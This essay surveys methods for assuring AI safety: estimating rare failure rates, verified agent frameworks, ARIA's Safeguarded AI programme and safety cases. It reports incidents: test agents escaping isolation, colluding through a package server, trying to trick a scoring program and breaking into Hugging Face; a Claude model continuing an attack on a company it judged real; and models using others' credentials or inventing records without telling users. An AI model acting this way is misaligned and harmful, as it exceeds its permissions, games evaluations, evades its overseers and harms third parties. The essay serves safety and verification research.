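Some methods estimate the rate of a failure that has never happened in a test. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published one in 2025. A model that gives a harmless answer to a prompt may still have had a small chance of giving a harmful one. For a specific harmful text, testers can calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities, as BEAVER does. Jones and colleagues found that the highest chances in a set of prompts grow in a regular way as the set gets larger, so developers can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment.

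In an invented example, the most dangerous of 10 typical prompts has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of producing the harmful text, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁵ chance. The exponent halves as the number of prompts grows a hundredfold. If this pattern continues, the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts has a chance of about 10⁻²·⁵, or one in 300. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly produce no harmful text, even though the predicted risk is much higher at a larger scale.

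Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and seeking power. For the most dangerous prompt, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for an early warning but rather loose for a guarantee. The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the pattern continues beyond the data. The forecast will miss a trigger that none of the test prompts contains, such as a claim that the prompt was written by the company's lawyers.

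In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center studied a more precise version of the problem. They took small language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each model would rank a given token as its top choice on inputs drawn from a fully specified distribution. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model about 4 billion times, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

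One of their approaches was importance sampling, which makes dangerous inputs more common in the test and then corrects for this. If P is the distribution of inputs in real use and Q is the one in the test, then

probability of failure = average over inputs x from Q of P(x)/Q(x) · fail(x),

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose one message in 10 million contains a phrase that always makes the agent fail. Testers put the phrase into half of 1,000 test messages and see about 500 failures. Each counts for 10⁻⁷/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁷/1,000 = 10⁻⁷, which is correct. Ten thousand ordinary tests would almost certainly have found nothing.

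The other approach fitted a probability distribution to the model's final internal values and calculated how often they would cross the point at which the output changes. It can produce an estimate without any example of a failure, but it requires assuming a shape for the distribution. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But if testers using importance sampling never discover the dangerous phrase, their estimate will be far too low and they will have no sign that anything is wrong. Moving from one token in a small model to a whole e-mail from a frontier model would also require a formal description of what users write, which nobody has.

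Developers of large models have turned to searching for rare failures without estimating their rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents, AI systems that change a task repeatedly until the model under test misbehaves. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials and models that invented records to replace lost data without telling the user. Such a search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs, because the agents chose their tasks to produce failures.

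### Independent trials and representative inputs

All these calculations are too optimistic if the tests are not independent. Suppose the mail agent's 10,000 tasks come from 400 templates with 25 variants each. If the agent handles one variant well, it will probably handle the others well too, so the 25 results carry less information than 25 unrelated ones. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) · ρ, where m is the number of variants and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 10,000 tests count as about 2,900 and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation for rare failures and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

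Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each replying to the model's last answer, has run one trial. Kaur illustrates the difficulty with Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced an answer judged worse than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the report did not give how many of the 1,640 answers were worse than a refusal, so the risk that a user will receive such an answer is unknown.

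A larger sample does not help if real tasks differ from the tests. Kaur compared two test suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot requests. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This difference is partly intentional, since the suites are designed to imitate attacks and most users are not attackers. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can check how well the suites imitate them.

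Developers can still bound the failure rate in real use if they can limit how much real use differs from the test. If no kind of task is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. For the mail agent, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. An attacker breaks this condition by finding one kind of message that makes the agent fail and sending only that kind.

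The judge that grades the answers can also be wrong. If it recognises only 80% of failures, 10,000 tests in which it finds no failures support no stronger a bound than 8,000 with a perfect judge. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, the company notes that AI judges may overlook harmful information and tend to prefer longer answers. They may pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning.

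Anthropic also criticises single-question tests, because users can obtain harmful information by gradually changing a request. In its example, someone planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question seems harmless by itself. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate. A model with a 1% chance of replying inappropriately to each message has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 messages, even if the user never becomes more persuasive.

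The company's other main criticism concerns refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, yet it would fail people who need support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic also advises developers to publish the statistical uncertainty of their results and to check AI judges against human experts.

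### The audit gap

Governments increasingly ask for evidence about properties that tests of this kind do not measure well. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, it compares the model access needed to produce the required evidence with the access outside evaluators normally have, and calls the difference the audit gap.

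Evaluators can usually see only what a model writes. None of the seven cases that Seth and Sankarapu discuss in detail could be fully checked from outputs alone. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because many of its tests concern properties visible in outputs. SB-53, a Californian law about catastrophic risks from AI, was the furthest from being checkable this way. These ratings involve judgement, since legal texts rarely specify what access to a model evaluators are assumed to have, but the overall result held under plausible changes to the disputed ratings.

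Seth and Sankarapu accept tests of outputs as sufficient evidence of bias, of robustness within stated limits and of the presence of an ability, but not of the absence of a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during tests can produce the same record as a model that has none. In that case, in Kaur's terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither 10 nor 10 billion clean tests would change the odds. A model that hides its objective imperfectly will sometimes reveal it, so clean tests provide some evidence against that possibility. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the model hides its objective, which the evaluators do not know.

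Seth and Sankarapu propose giving evaluators access to a model's internal values. They cite probes that detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These results may not carry over to lies like those Cooney and colleagues tested. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

Deeper access to a model helps with some auditing questions more than others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures how far one of these resources can replace another in three auditing tasks. Data and computing power mattered most for estimating how unequally a model treats different groups, while access to the model's internal values improved the estimates only slightly. Access mattered much more elsewhere in the study.

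The audits can also contain errors. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied audits that reword a benchmark's questions to see whether it measures what it is meant to measure. They found five kinds of technical fault that can lead to a false conclusion without being visible in the published numbers. When they applied a six-point check to their own audit of two models and five benchmarks, none of the results passed as confirmed.

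AI companies nevertheless draw conclusions about what their tests have not found. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cites Anthropic's judgement, made with moderate confidence, that its Mythos Preview model probably has no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous. This assumes that Anthropic's assessment would have found such tendencies. Some support comes from auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden fault and another tries to find it. Redwood Research argues that neither these games nor current tests of models' abilities strongly support the assumption. Auditing games do provide the positive control that Kaur asks for, but their success rate applies to a real model only if its faults are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

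## Proofs about the software around a model

A hidden fault in a model does less damage if the software around the model limits what it can do. Engineers can often prove that such software works, even when the model is far too large for any verifier. The mail gate is a very small example. Engineers have also verified an operating system kernel and the core of an agent framework, and AI systems now write some of the proofs.

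### Why ordinary programs are easier to verify

Verifiers can prove properties of small neural networks, which are also programs. Ordinary programs are easier to verify because programmers divide them into functions, each with a purpose that somebody can state. Suppose the mail gate uses a function that returns "true" only for addresses on the company's list. Once an engineer has proved this, they can use the result in the proof about the gate without examining the function again. A program with a thousand functions then needs roughly a thousand short proofs, and a change to one function usually affects only a few of them.

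A trained network has no such parts. Almost every weight can influence almost every output, so a verifier has to analyze them all together. When a program's code is too complicated for a proof, a programmer can rewrite it more simply, but nobody can do that with a few thousand weights.

Ordinary programs also tend to have usable specifications, because the property to be proved concerns data the program handles. For example, an address either matches an entry on the list or does not.

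### The seL4 kernel and the HACMS programme

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the processor and memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's C code always behaves as its specification describes.

*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), puts the work on the proof at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need almost 3,000 person-years.

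The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code were all correct. Further proofs can remove some of these assumptions. CompCert, for example, is a C compiler whose developers proved that its output behaves like the source program. According to ARIA, that took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. The kernel and compiler proofs both still assume that the hardware is correct.

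DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested such software on real vehicles in its HACMS programme (2012–2017). The teams built verified software, including seL4, into vehicles such as a full-sized helicopter, and expert attackers then tried to break in. In one test, the attackers started with full control of the helicopter's camera software but could not reach the flight controls. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter by ARIA's Nora Ammann in SoTA Letters, cites the programme as evidence that verified software can withstand expert attack.

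A failed attack is limited evidence of security by itself, since a better team might have succeeded. The proof adds a reason to expect other attacks on the same components to fail too. Nobody had verified the camera software, but this wasn't necessary because the kernel confined it. Likewise, an AI model can go unverified inside a verified agent framework that confines it.

### A verified agent framework

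An agent framework is the program that passes a model's requests to tools and returns the results. In May 2026, Moon and Varshney published a proof about the core of PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework of this kind. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proceeded as follows:

1. They listed the types of action that the model can request. PocketFlow's interface has four.
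2. They wrote a policy. The agent may read files only inside one folder, call only the tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.
3. They represented the model as a procedure with no content. Dafny must then allow for every value of the permitted types, a technique that verification researchers call havoc.
4. They described a simplified version of the framework and proved that it obeys the policy whatever actions it receives.
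5. They proved that every step of the detailed version matches a step of the simplified one, with the same action and a corresponding effect.
6. Dafny translated the verified program into Python, and a short piece of ordinary code connected it to a real model.

The framework can permit a type of action without permitting every action of that type. Reading a file is a permitted type, so the model can request any file on the computer. The proof shows that the framework refuses requests for files outside the permitted folder.

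Moon and Varshney write the policy as a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the framework's state before a step, a is the requested action, e is the effect the framework produces and s′ is the state afterwards. A refused action counts as a step with no effect. The theorem assumes that the simplified version satisfies the condition at every step for every possible sequence of actions. It also assumes that the detailed version matches the simplified one as described in step 5, so that a detailed step is safe whenever the matching simplified step is. Under these assumptions, the detailed version satisfies its own form of the policy at every step, regardless of what chooses the actions.

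We can prove this by feeding the actions from any run of the detailed version to the simplified one. The two start in matching states, and step 5 ensures that they stay matched throughout. The simplified run is safe because the first assumption covers every sequence of actions, so the detailed run is safe too. The proof does not depend on the model's abilities, training or goals.

The trusted base contains the policy, the definitions that link the two versions, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into an action. The deployed system must also have effect exclusivity, meaning that no effect can bypass the verified program. The theorem does not cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware.

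Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the computer. Most sandboxes are unverified. A flaw in the Linux kernel that let ordinary users gain full control went unnoticed for almost ten years before its disclosure in 2026. A sandbox and a verified framework still protect better together, because an attacker has to get past both.

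### The framework applied to the mail agent

PocketFlow's policy would not be enough for the mail agent. It checks whether a tool is on the approved list, so if the mail tool is on it, the agent could call that tool with any address. The company would have to extend the policy to the tool's arguments, which the theorem allows:

if the effect is "send a message to address x", then x is on the company's list.

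If hidden instructions in an incoming message lead the model to try to e-mail a customer's file to an outsider, the framework blocks the e-mail without needing to detect the attack.

The policy must cover every type of action that can send information out. If the agent can also open web pages, it could put the customer's details into a web address and request that page, and the rule about e-mail would not apply. The company could remove this action or allow only certain websites, which would strengthen the guarantee but make the agent less useful.

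As with the simple gate, the theorem does not cover whether the agent tells the truth, because the policy can depend only on actions, effects and the framework's recorded state. The company could cover refund dates by connecting the framework to its accounts, putting the date in a separate field, and requiring that field to match the accounts. The date would then be correct as long as the accounts are. The agent could still mislead the customer in the rest of the message, for example by implying that he has no right to appeal. To prevent that, the company would have to replace free text with fixed templates, which would leave little need for a language model.

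### Contracts that require a proof for each action

A fixed rule can be too strict when safety depends on the whole course of a task. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the agent must prove that each action complies with an agreed contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI agent books a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

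A program called the Airlock controls all the agent's tools. Before each call, it works out what the agent has to prove:

- at least one outcome is possible according to the description of the tool;
- the contract holds in every outcome that the description allows, including the states during the call.

These statements must be true in every situation consistent with what the agent can see. The agent sends a proof in Lean with its request, and the Airlock runs the tool only if the proof is valid. Enforcing a total budget therefore doesn't require a limit on single payments. The agent can choose the amounts and order of payments as long as it proves before each one that the total, including fees, stays within 2,000 euros.

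Without the requirement that at least one outcome is possible, the contract would count as holding even for a request that the tool's description does not cover. Such a request would have no described outcomes, so "the contract holds in every outcome" would be true because there would be nothing to check.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds throughout for any agent, including a malicious one, as long as the assumptions about the system are correct. One assumption is that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do. If a hotel can add a charge that the description omits, the agent may exceed the budget even with a valid proof.

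The hotel rule contains a judgement, so the two sides choose a model and a prompt in advance and count the model's rating as the truth. The contract guarantees that every booked hotel received at least a 7 from that model, but not that the family will like the hotel. A company could add a clause about honest messages in the same way, but that clause would guarantee only that the chosen model rated every message as honest.

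### How far AI has reduced the cost of proofs

Such systems would be impractical if each proof took experts months to write. But AI systems have become good at finding proofs, and a sound checker can verify a proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model had to write a program and enough of a proof for a verifier to accept the program. ARIA reports the success rates of general-purpose models in three languages.

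| Language | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Part of the gap comes from the languages. Dafny uses an automatic solver for much of the reasoning, while a proof in Lean often has to spell out more of the steps. The rates are a year old, and the best models have improved a lot since, so the rates probably understate what is possible in late 2026. But they may also overstate the models' ability, because benchmark tasks are mostly short and come with a finished specification.

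Work on real software gives a better idea of what AI can do. In early 2026, the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to write a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. SoTA Letters reports that the team also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Ciliberto and colleagues mention another 2026 project in which a language model developed a substantial proof that a compiler is correct. A similar task took CompCert's developers six person-years.

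Moon and Varshney also had AI write their specifications and proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploring the code and Claude Opus 4.7 doing most of the reasoning. They ran the process four times on two small agents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. That is far less work than a team of experts would need, but PocketFlow is much simpler than an operating system kernel. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried a larger framework such as LangChain, where an agent may have dozens of types of action.

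These results suggest that AI has made proofs much cheaper for small programs with clear specifications, but none of them gives a cost per line that can fairly be compared with seL4's.

### Proofs of the wrong specification

When proofs are easy to produce, fewer people work through the details by hand, so mistakes in specifications matter more. For example, a program that copied each file without compressing it would also satisfy the property proved for zlib, because it would return the original data every time. The property does not guarantee smaller files or a format that other programs can read, and users of zlib need both.

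An AI that writes both the program and the specification could make the proof easy by describing whatever the program already does. Moon and Varshney reduced this risk by hiding the program from the AI while it wrote the safety property. Each specification then had to pass three tests. Dafny had to be able to read it, and had to reject the result both when the researchers deliberately weakened the proof and when they inserted a plausible error.

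One kind of mistake passed all three tests. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the AI see the program while it wrote the safety property. The second agent searched documents, but the property's template had no field for searches. When the AI could see this mismatch, it left the closest field empty, which made the property true because the field contained nothing that could violate it.

The equivalent for the mail agent would be a proof that every address in the log of sent messages is on the list, when the program never writes to the log. Dafny would accept the proof, but the agent could send mail to anyone. When the program was hidden, the AI used the nearest field to represent the agent's real action, and the property still restricted something. Moon and Varshney propose another automatic test to check that each part of the property applies to at least one situation that can occur.

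Such a test can find an empty rule but not a missing one. If nobody thought of blind copies, no automatic check will add them to the policy. ARIA accepts in its call for proposals that both the specification and the list of expected attacks may be incomplete, so it pays for an independent team to attack each verified system. The team has full access to the developers' work and spends one week of every eight-week cycle looking for ways in.

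### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's call belongs to Safeguarded AI, the largest public attempt to build what Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA published the first version of the plan in February 2024 (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI V1.2*, 2024) and announced £59 million for it that April.

The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to check the actions of other AI agents. ARIA compared the intended guarantees to those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It hoped to demonstrate a scalable version in one field by the end of the programme, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

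In the first of the work's three parts, a group of teams would develop the mathematics and software for world models, specifications and proofs. The second part was to train AI systems to use these tools, and the third was to apply the result to problems such as running energy networks or planning clinical trials. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the second part, and funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

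In November 2025, ARIA cancelled that part shortly before the final applications were due. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce, so a dedicated team would add much less. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed. ARIA would instead extend the tools and publish them for any AI system to use.

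Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to rely on dedicated wires, but many of their connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. He added that AI companies could use the verification tools in training. A model that must prove its code correct in all cases has fewer ways to cheat than one that only has to pass tests.

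Soon afterwards, ARIA dropped the third part's planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, but let existing projects finish. It had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. According to the *Safeguarded AI* programme page, this depended on the possibility that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, and by then they had. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

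The programme adopted a new plan in May 2026, and Ammann gives two reasons for the change in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18 million went to tools meant to let large groups of AI agents build proofs in parallel while people check the specifications and assumptions. International agreement on using gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme turned to making society more resilient to attacks. Cybersecurity is the first application, and energy, transport and medical devices may follow.

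ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Even if every project succeeded completely, many attacks would still be possible. ARIA estimates in its call that attacks that involve neither deceiving people nor tampering with suppliers account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

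### What the change says about the original design

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before anyone had built a gatekeeper, so the decision is not evidence that the design fails technically. There is also no evidence yet that the design works. The planned second phase of applications would have been its first serious test outside software. Work on the theory of world models continues without that test.

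Dalrymple still considers the design technically feasible. In a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said the plan had wrongly assumed that every country and company with enough computing power would agree to use AI this way. He now expects some dangerous AI systems to appear regardless and wants the tools to help well-behaved systems defend against them. In 2022 he estimated that the original plan would take five to ten years, which he now considers too slow. He expects the first useful tools for world models at the end of 2027.

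One reason for the change is that ARIA now expects general-purpose models to write proofs without special training. This supports the design, because critics doubted that anyone could produce enough proofs.

The other reason is Dalrymple's own estimate of how much the design could do, which supports Hatfield-Dodds's objection that competing developers will keep using unverified systems where those do more. In the design's strictest form, a very capable AI would work in isolation on problems with exactly one correct answer, such as finding the best face mask under about 50 ranked criteria, so it would have no freedom to hide anything harmful in its answer. He estimates that such tasks produce 5% to 12% of economic output, so a company that limited itself to them would give up most of what customers pay for.

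Focusing on cybersecurity also avoids the hardest part of the original design. A proof about a firewall needs a precise description of the code, the processor and the network traffic, all of which engineers designed. It doesn't need a model of how a drug acts in the body or how people respond to advice. The eight projects can therefore show whether AI makes large proofs practical, but even if all succeed, they will not resolve Dickson's doubts about proofs that depend on biology.

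## Safety cases and the incidents of 2026

A proof about a firewall or a mail gate covers one component. Before a company deploys a whole AI system, it has to combine such proofs with test results and with judgements about everything nobody has proved or measured. A safety case is a written argument that combines them. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, after its models had attacked another company during a test.

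### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument is a tree whose top claim is something like "this system is safe enough for this use". The sub-claims below it should together imply the top claim, and each sub-claim has its own supporting evidence. A safety case also lists the assumptions that the argument needs but does not try to establish.

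This structure helps reviewers find weak points. They can ask whether the evidence supports a sub-claim, whether all the sub-claims could be true while the top claim is false, and what would happen if an assumption failed.

Safety cases became a legal requirement for Britain's offshore oil industry after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had mainly followed detailed rules, but now each had to identify the dangers of its own platform and explain to a regulator how it controlled them. This approach suits AI because new models bring dangers that existing rules don't cover.

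### A safety case for the mail agent

Suppose a company wants its mail agent to answer customers' questions about refunds. The top claim is that the agent is safe enough to do this for the next six months. The evidence below is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strength | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message goes to an address off the list | A proof about the mail gate | Universal | Every route out passes through the gate |
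| Fewer than 1 message in 1,000 gives a wrong refund date | 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without an error | Distributional, with 95% confidence | Real tasks resemble the sample |
| The agent does not try to mislead customers | 500 conversations in which testers found no attempt | Empirical | The agent behaves the same way outside tests |
| Staff can stop the agent within ten minutes of an alert | Two successful drills | Empirical | Someone is on duty and takes the alert seriously |
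| The remaining risk is acceptable | A manager's comparison with the mistakes of human staff | Judgement | The manager has thought of every serious harm |

Even a perfect proof in the first row adds little support to the top claim if the other rows are weak. Suppose a reviewer assigns the five sub-claims probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90%, 95% and 80%. The chances of error add up to 41%, so the probability that all five are true is at least 59%. If the errors are independent, that probability is 64%. Raising the first sub-claim's probability from 99% to 99.99% would raise the 59% minimum by about one percentage point.

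Inferring the top claim from the sub-claims also takes judgement. If nobody thought to include a sub-claim about the agent revealing one customer's details to another, all five could be true and the agent could still cause serious harm.

### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

In aviation, regulators set the standard for "safe enough", so the company would not have to make up its own. They limit each possible catastrophic failure to one occurrence in a billion flight hours, a figure they derived from accident records. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore wanted all such faults together to cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this limit equally among them,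 which gave one in a billion for each.

Nuclear regulators also use numbers. The US benchmark for reactor core damage is one accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, which averages one per century across about 100 reactors.

Engineers can argue that a design meets such targets because they know how often pumps, valves and sensors fail, and can calculate how often several will fail together. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates. Developers also cannot divide a total risk among the 100 worst things a general assistant might do, because nobody can list them. They cannot measure such low rates directly either, because that would take billions of tests.

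AI companies have not agreed on a numerical limit for acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a highly capable model. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Two careful reviewers could agree on all the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether its risks are sufficiently low.

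### The Hugging Face breach

Any safety case for an AI system depends on assumptions about how well developers can contain and monitor their models. Several incidents in 2026 tested those assumptions.

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no direct internet connection but could fetch software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI assumed this arrangement would keep them off the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI accepts that removing the direct connection was not enough, because the agents could exploit shared services that had their own internet connections.

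Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

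A second false assumption helps explain why they cheated. OpenAI had meant to give the agents difficult tasks, but some were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

- By 26 May, agents in a training run had reached the internet through the package server. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission at around that time.
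- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but advised that stopping the run was not necessary.
- On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of the package server. They took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents began using another flaw in the same software to reach the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not link the attack to the agents until 20 July, after another alert on 19 July. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack.

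OpenAI then shut down the main model involved, removed the package server from the environment where agents run, and expanded its monitoring. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

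These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into a real organisation's systems (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests*, 2026). The earliest happened in April.

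In these tests, the model had to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated network. Anthropic assumed that the test machines had no internet access and told the model so in its prompts. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left the machines connected, so there was no barrier for the model to break through.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the connection. Two of the three organisations learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them on 27 July, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the end of the month. It suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first evidence. It also promised to monitor test records more closely and check outside partners' equipment more strictly.

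*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had received false information about where they were. That false information explains a good deal of what happened, but not all of it. One model stopped when it concluded that the system it had entered was real. Claude Opus 4.7, which had reached a real company with the same name as the fictional target, continued its attack after concluding that the company was probably real. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this "the only case" of its kind.

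The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. That rate depends on how many machines had a working connection and how often a fictional target resembled a real one, so it is not an estimate of how often Claude would attack a real system.

### Which failures a proof would have covered

The table takes five failures from these incidents and gives the property that somebody would have had to prove to prevent each one.

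| Failure | Property to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents took control of the package server | The server gives administrator rights only to administrators | The server is a large commercial program that nobody has verified |
| Agents exchanged messages through the server | One agent's actions never affect what another agent can see | The server lets its users see one another's activity |
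| Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet | The network configuration contains no route to the internet | The proof must use the configuration actually in force |
| OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue | A run stops automatically after a serious alert | False alarms would stop many harmless runs |
| Opus 4.7 continued its attack | The model never attacks a system it believes is real | No method can prove this about a frontier model |

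A proof would have been most useful against the agents' takeover of the package server. The property to prove is easy to state and concerns ordinary software. The verified kernel in DARPA's helicopter contained attackers in a similar way. But before AI could help with proofs, a program as large as the package server would have taken many years to verify, and OpenAI had no particular reason to choose that program to verify.

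The messages between agents are harder to rule out, because the agents could send them without exploiting a software flaw, using only the permissions they had for installing packages. As METR understands it, the server's makers never designed it to keep users apart, so a proof that the server met its specification would not have prevented the messages. OpenAI would have had to add isolation to the specification and then either give each agent its own copy of the server or redesign the server.

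Proofs can help with misconfigured networks too. Some cloud companies offer tools that calculate from a network's settings whether a given machine can reach the internet. Running such a tool before every test would probably have revealed Anthropic's problem, provided the tool had access to Irregular's settings. A written sub-claim that "the test machines have no internet access" would at least have led people to ask who had checked.

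The staff on duty investigated the alert on 27 June and made the wrong decision. Verified software could stop a run when nobody answers an alert, but it would not have helped here because the staff did answer. Stopping every run after a serious alert would have worked, but it would also have interrupted many harmless runs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic now claim

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new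 level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the technical advice. Developers should remove faulty tasks from the training data and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits above which training cannot continue. They should also use their own models to search for ways out of the sandbox, and keep records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The programs that score a model should not see its written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its intentions when writing it.

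Under the guidelines, several senior managers should also review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a model's output, for example as training data for another model, in case they later find that the first model was misaligned.

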